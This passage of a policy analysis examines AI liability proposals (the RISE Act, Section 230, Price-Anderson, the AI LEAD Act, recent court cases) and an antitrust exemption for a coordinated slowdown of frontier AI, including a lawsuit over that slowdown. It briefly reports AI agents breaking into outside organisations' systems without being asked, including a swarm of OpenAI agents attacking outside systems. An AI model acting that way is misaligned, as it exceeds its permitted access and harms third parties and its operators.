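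But published documents are weak evidence of care, because a developer can accurately describe a poor test. Requiring it to publish the description gives it no reason to run a better test, and a liability shield removes part of the reason it had. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that certification would encourage companies to do the minimum and then stop looking for new dangers, since a company that found one might later be accused of causing harm intentionally.

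The RISE Act partly guards against this by giving developers 30 days to update their documents after they discover a serious new kind of failure. A developer that misses this deadline loses its protection if the missing update causes someone harm. But the 30 days start only when the developer discovers the failure, so a developer that avoids looking for failures has less to report. Lummis could have fixed this by making regular testing after release a condition of immunity.

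Even under a well-designed liability shield, someone still bears the losses. If the tumour patient can't recover damages from the developer and the radiologist did nothing wrong, the patient bears the cost of treatment and lost wages. Legislators may decide that a product is worth this, but they could then compensate the patient, as Congress did for people injured by vaccines.

### Section 230

Both sides cite Section 230 as a precedent. This 1996 law generally stops courts from treating an online platform as the publisher of what its users post. Congress passed it partly in response to a 1995 New York court ruling that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory message, in part because Prodigy moderated its message boards. A service that ignored its users' posts would have been safer. Section 230 removed this penalty for moderating, and supporters of AI safe harbours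 say they likewise want to stop the law from penalising responsible behaviour.

However, Section 230 protects platforms whether or not they moderate responsibly. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that it protected AOL even though the victim of a hoax had told the company about the false posts. In 2019 another appeals court rejected most of Matthew Herrick's lawsuit against the dating app Grindr. Herrick's former boyfriend had used fake profiles on the app to send hundreds of men to his home and workplace, and Herrick said Grindr had ignored his repeated complaints.

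Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act probably helped American platforms grow, but it's a poor model for AI. It protects a company from liability for someone else's words, and the victim can at least try to sue whoever wrote them. A chatbot generates its own answers, so if the developer is immune, there may be nobody left to sue. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said that it doesn't cover generative AI.

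### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is a closer precedent for catastrophic risks. Private companies were reluctant to build nuclear plants because an accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. Congress capped the industry's liability for an accident but required operators to arrange a way to pay victims.

Operators of large reactors must now carry $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country has to contribute, up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. This shared pool gives each company a financial interest in the safety of its competitors' plants. Victims of a serious accident don't have to prove the operator was careless.

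The Act still subsidises nuclear power. In 2016 Japan's government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster, including the clean-up, at about $190 billion, nearly 12 times the American pool. Congress has promised to consider further compensation if the pool runs out, but any payment to victims would depend on a future vote.

The Illinois bill offered a much worse bargain than Price-Anderson, which protects nuclear operators after the industry has paid about $16 billion. AI developers would have paid nothing. To copy Price-Anderson, the bill would have had to require each frontier developer to buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund. Insurers would struggle to price the policies, because nobody has good data on AI catastrophes. They had the same problem with reactors in 1957, which is partly why the government originally provided cover above the private insurance.

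### What the courts have decided

The few court decisions so far don't suggest that developers lose automatically. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. The court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT can make mistakes, so the kind of disclosure that the RISE Act would encourage already helped a developer under existing law.

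The same month, a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. The companies involved agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

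In a second Florida case, a widow is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. The widow has replied that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

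AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, raise a different problem. In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that under the federal hacking law, a person, not the AI agent, does the "accessing". Techdirt's *Negligence stories* notes that it is hard to work out which person. The user may not have known that the agent would break into anything, and the developer may not have known what the user asked for.

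California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care.

### Bills that would widen liability

In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let people sue a developer over a defective design, a missing warning or a broken promise about what the product does. Hawley compared AI to a toy car, saying that parents can sue the maker if a defective one injures their child (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025).

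The bill has a section on unconscionable limits on liability, the sort of problem Utah found in Doctronic's terms of service. It would also require foreign developers to appoint an American agent to receive legal papers. That requirement partly addresses OpenAI's complaint that Chinese competitors could ignore rules that American companies must follow.

Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. One provision supports the industry's complaint that liability is unpredictable. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* explains that the bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. That might help past victims, but it can't make companies more careful with products they have already released.

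Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws, published a draft bill of nearly 300 pages in March 2026. According to *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (Stone, 2026), the bill would have given developers and companies that use AI a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. It would also have overridden state AI regulation.

The later proposals responded to AI agents. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed making developers and operators both criminally and civilly liable for such hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). The senators argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants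 Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Civil liability should have that effect, because developers can restrict what their agents can access. Criminal liability is harder to justify unless prosecutors must prove that someone at the company knew of the danger.

*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Third parties most need a right to sue, because they never agreed to use the product.

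The Senate talks between Ted Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar also covered liability before they stalled. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the draft would have required developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes, and would have overridden state AI laws. The senators hadn't published a text, so outsiders couldn't tell whether victims would be able to sue a developer that broke this duty.

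Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and are preparing bills on AI testing, consumer protection and liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Trump could veto the bills, but Hawley's and Blackburn's proposals show that some Republicans also want developers to face more lawsuits.

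## Antitrust exemptions for cooperation on safety

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for an exemption from antitrust law, which limits what competitors may agree among themselves, so that competing AI developers could be more cautious together. Companies usually seek exemptions to sell a product sooner or more cheaply. Supporters of an antitrust exemption argue that a developer that slows down alone would lose too much ground to its competitors. Opponents suspect that the largest AI companies would use the exemption to protect themselves from competition.

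### Why a safety pact may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law since 1890, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal whatever the reason. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against any benefits to it. If two developers agreed to hold back a finished model, they would limit what customers could buy, so a court might refuse to consider their reasons. A court would probably weigh the competitive harms and benefits of an agreement to run the same safety test.

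Good intentions are a poor defence in an antitrust case. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids led to unsafe work. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the society and rejected the argument that competition itself was unreasonable. Developers who say that competition makes AI dangerous would be making much the same argument.

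Regulators have also seen companies slow down technology for bad reasons. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to delay equipment that reduced smog, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Those cases involved technology that protected the public. AI developers say they want to slow technology that endangers the public, but a vague agreement about "pace" could slow safety work too.

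Competitors can already share a good deal. A developer can publish its safety research, warn others about a new hacking technique or invite outside testers. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published safety tests of each other's models. The two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by the lawyer Evan Miller, argues in its summary that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

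The legal risk grows as the information companies share gets closer to their business plans. If Anthropic tells OpenAI how someone tricked its model into describing a nerve agent, OpenAI can fix the same fault in its own model. If Anthropic reveals when its next model will come out, OpenAI learns how hard it has to compete.

### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) writes that two developments convinced him that companies must improve their models more slowly. One was AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

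Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do on its own. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He acknowledged that parts of the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

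The waiver belongs to that second step. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, describes it as permission for competitors to discuss safety without the discussions themselves creating a legal problem. Governments would only have to allow the talks, not take part. But a waiver that covered only talks would leave out any limit on progress that the companies then agreed to, which is the riskiest part.

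Other accounts describe a bigger request. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration's term "moat-digging" means building a barrier that keeps competitors out.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed Amodei the same day and promised to give evaluators similar access. He soon added that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). He was right about giving evaluators access, improving testing and holding back a model, because a company can do all of these alone. But a joint speed limit requires companies to agree with each other, and that agreement would still carry legal risk.

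### Why each company races

An example shows why a developer might want a binding agreement. Suppose companies A and B share a market that yields $20 billion in profit. If they move at the same speed, each earns $10 billion. If only one races, it earns $14 billion and the other earns $6 billion. Each company that races also adds $3 billion to each company's expected accident costs, through lawsuits and lost customers. The table shows what each company earns after those costs, in billions of dollars.

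| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A: 10, B: 10 | A: 3, B: 11 |
| A races | A: 11, B: 3 | A: 4, B: 4 |

Whatever B does, A earns $1 billion more by racing, and the same is true for B. So both race and earn $4 billion each, when they could have earned $10 billion each if both had slowed down.

Talking doesn't change these numbers, because each company still gains by breaking its word. A penalty of more than $1 billion for racing would remove that gain. With a $2 billion penalty, for example, a company that raced while the other slowed down would earn $9 billion, less than the $10 billion it would earn by slowing down too. If the chance of getting caught were only one in two, the penalty would have to exceed $2 billion. A pact therefore needs someone who can see what is happening inside each company, which is the main reason to want Amodei's evaluators. It also needs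 to be legal, because a court won't enforce a contract that breaks antitrust law.

Real developers can sometimes do better than the table suggests. They compete year after year, so A could slow down now and speed up later if B cheats. But this threat is weak if the first company to build self-improving AI gains a lead that nobody can close. A pact between two companies also does little to slow a third that refuses to join, especially one in China.

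The same table describes a price war if "slows down" becomes "keeps prices high" and "races" becomes "cuts prices". Both sellers would like to stop, but antitrust law deliberately keeps them from agreeing to do so, because their customers benefit from the lower prices. So developers' shared preference for slowing down isn't enough to show that the public should let them agree to it. That also depends on the effects on people the table leaves out, including customers who would wait longer for better models and strangers whom an accident might hurt.

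### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They claim a slowdown would harm them by making paid AI subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages.

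The lawsuit *Buist v. Anthropic* relies almost entirely on executives' public statements. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other companies' replies as acceptance. The complaint calls the agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

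The complaint also cites Amodei's waiver request as proof that the companies knew coordination was legally risky, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof that they went ahead anyway. The first inference is weak, and if courts accepted it, companies would be afraid to ask whether a plan was legal. A remark by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, may be more useful to the subscribers. He said in mid-September that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

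Still, working together on safety could mean comparing test results. The subscribers need facts suggesting that the companies accepted a limit on their own progress, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that similar behaviour alone isn't enough. They would also have to show that they got a worse service as a result, though nobody can observe the models the companies would otherwise have released. As of early December, the court doesn't appear to have ruled on any of this.

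### The objections to a pact

A slowdown could raise prices even if the companies never discussed them. Suppose the price of a given level of AI performance halves every year. If a pact delayed progress by six months, customers would pay about 41 percent more at any given time than without the pact. Avoiding a catastrophe may justify that increase, but customers would pay it rather than the companies that agreed to the delay.

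A pact can also shut out smaller companies, and safety standards are an effective way to do it because few people want to argue against safety. In 1980 American makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote plastic conduit out of its model code. They won narrowly, and the Supreme Court later refused to exempt their conduct from antitrust law. Large AI developers could similarly agree on tests that only they can afford. A pact that slowed only the leaders might help smaller companies catch up, but that gives the leaders a reason to insist that everyone join.

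*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the exemption request "a ruse". That is hard to establish, because a company can sincerely fear a technology and also profit from restricting it. The terms of an exemption are a better guide to its likely effects than the motives of the people requesting it.

Dave Karpf's objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) is about public control. He accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they become inconvenient. Amodei compares his proposed evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervision works because the government requires it and can punish banks. He also asks who would pay the evaluators, since they may end up applying for jobs at the company if they earn much less than the staff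 around them.

Karpf's criticism that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself fits the waiver well. If officials only permit the talks, the companies decide how fast a technology that affects everyone should advance, and the public may not learn what they decided. The criticism goes too far as a description of the whole essay, because Amodei also asks governments to require evaluators at other developers.

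### Alternatives to an exemption

Developers could get some legal protection without a new exemption, and a government could slow them down without any agreement between them.

| Option | What it would cover | Could customers still sue? |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption passed by Congress | Whatever the law lists, possibly including a joint slowdown | Not over conduct the law protects |
| Guidance from the antitrust agencies | Types of cooperation that the agencies consider low-risk | Yes |
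| Review letter from the Justice Department | One plan that the companies describe in advance | Yes |
| Existing law on joint research | Shared research and testing, but not limits on separate work | Yes, usually for actual damages only, if the companies notify the agencies |
| Speed limit or safety duty set by law | Every developer the law names | Not for an illegal agreement, if each company is only obeying the law |

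Only an exemption passed by Congress would reliably stop a case like *Buist*. An administration's informal approval can't provide the same protection. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defense that federal officials had known about and tolerated their price-fixing. For the same reason, the White House accord of September 2026 wouldn't protect its signatories.

In 2015, Congress passed a law that let companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability, but didn't allow them to fix prices, organise boycotts or exchange future competitive plans. Congress could pass a similar exemption for sharing information about dangerous AI capabilities. An agreement to slow down AI development would need a broader exemption, because a schedule for future models is a competitive plan. If Congress wanted to allow such an agreement, it could require that officials attend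 the meetings, that the terms be published and that the agreement have an end date.

An American exemption wouldn't protect the companies in Europe. Constantin notes that the European Union abolished individual exemptions from its competition rules in 2004, and that its only informal safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

Guidance is quicker than a law and helps small developers as well as large ones. It would be particularly useful now, because in December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

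A review letter suits a more specific plan. Companies describe what they want to do, and the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to sue. The companies have to write down their terms, and the department usually publishes its answer. Like a no-action letter, a review letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs, and the department can change its position. The process can be slow, but during the Covid pandemic the department promised to answer urgent requests within a week.

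The law on joint research, first passed in 1984, would help developers that wanted to build safety tests together. Courts must weigh the benefits of such a project, and companies that notify the antitrust agencies avoid triple damages. But the protection generally doesn't extend to restrictions on members' other research, so it wouldn't cover developers that shared a safety laboratory and also agreed to slow their separate work on new models.

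A law could slow every AI developer without a pact between them. In 1969, American tobacco companies offered to stop advertising on television and radio, and asked for antitrust protection so that they could do it together. Congress banned the advertisements instead. A similar law for AI developers could supply the penalty that the racing example requires, and it would also bind companies that refused to sign a pact. It would be harder to write than the advertising ban, because officials can recognise a cigarette advertisement much more easily than a dangerous rate of progress.

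Amodei moved towards this option in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines legislation that would include outside audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Large developers could still shape such a law to suit themselves, but they would have to do it through a public vote. They don't need an exemption to campaign for it, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that antitrust law generally doesn't stop competitors from lobbying together.
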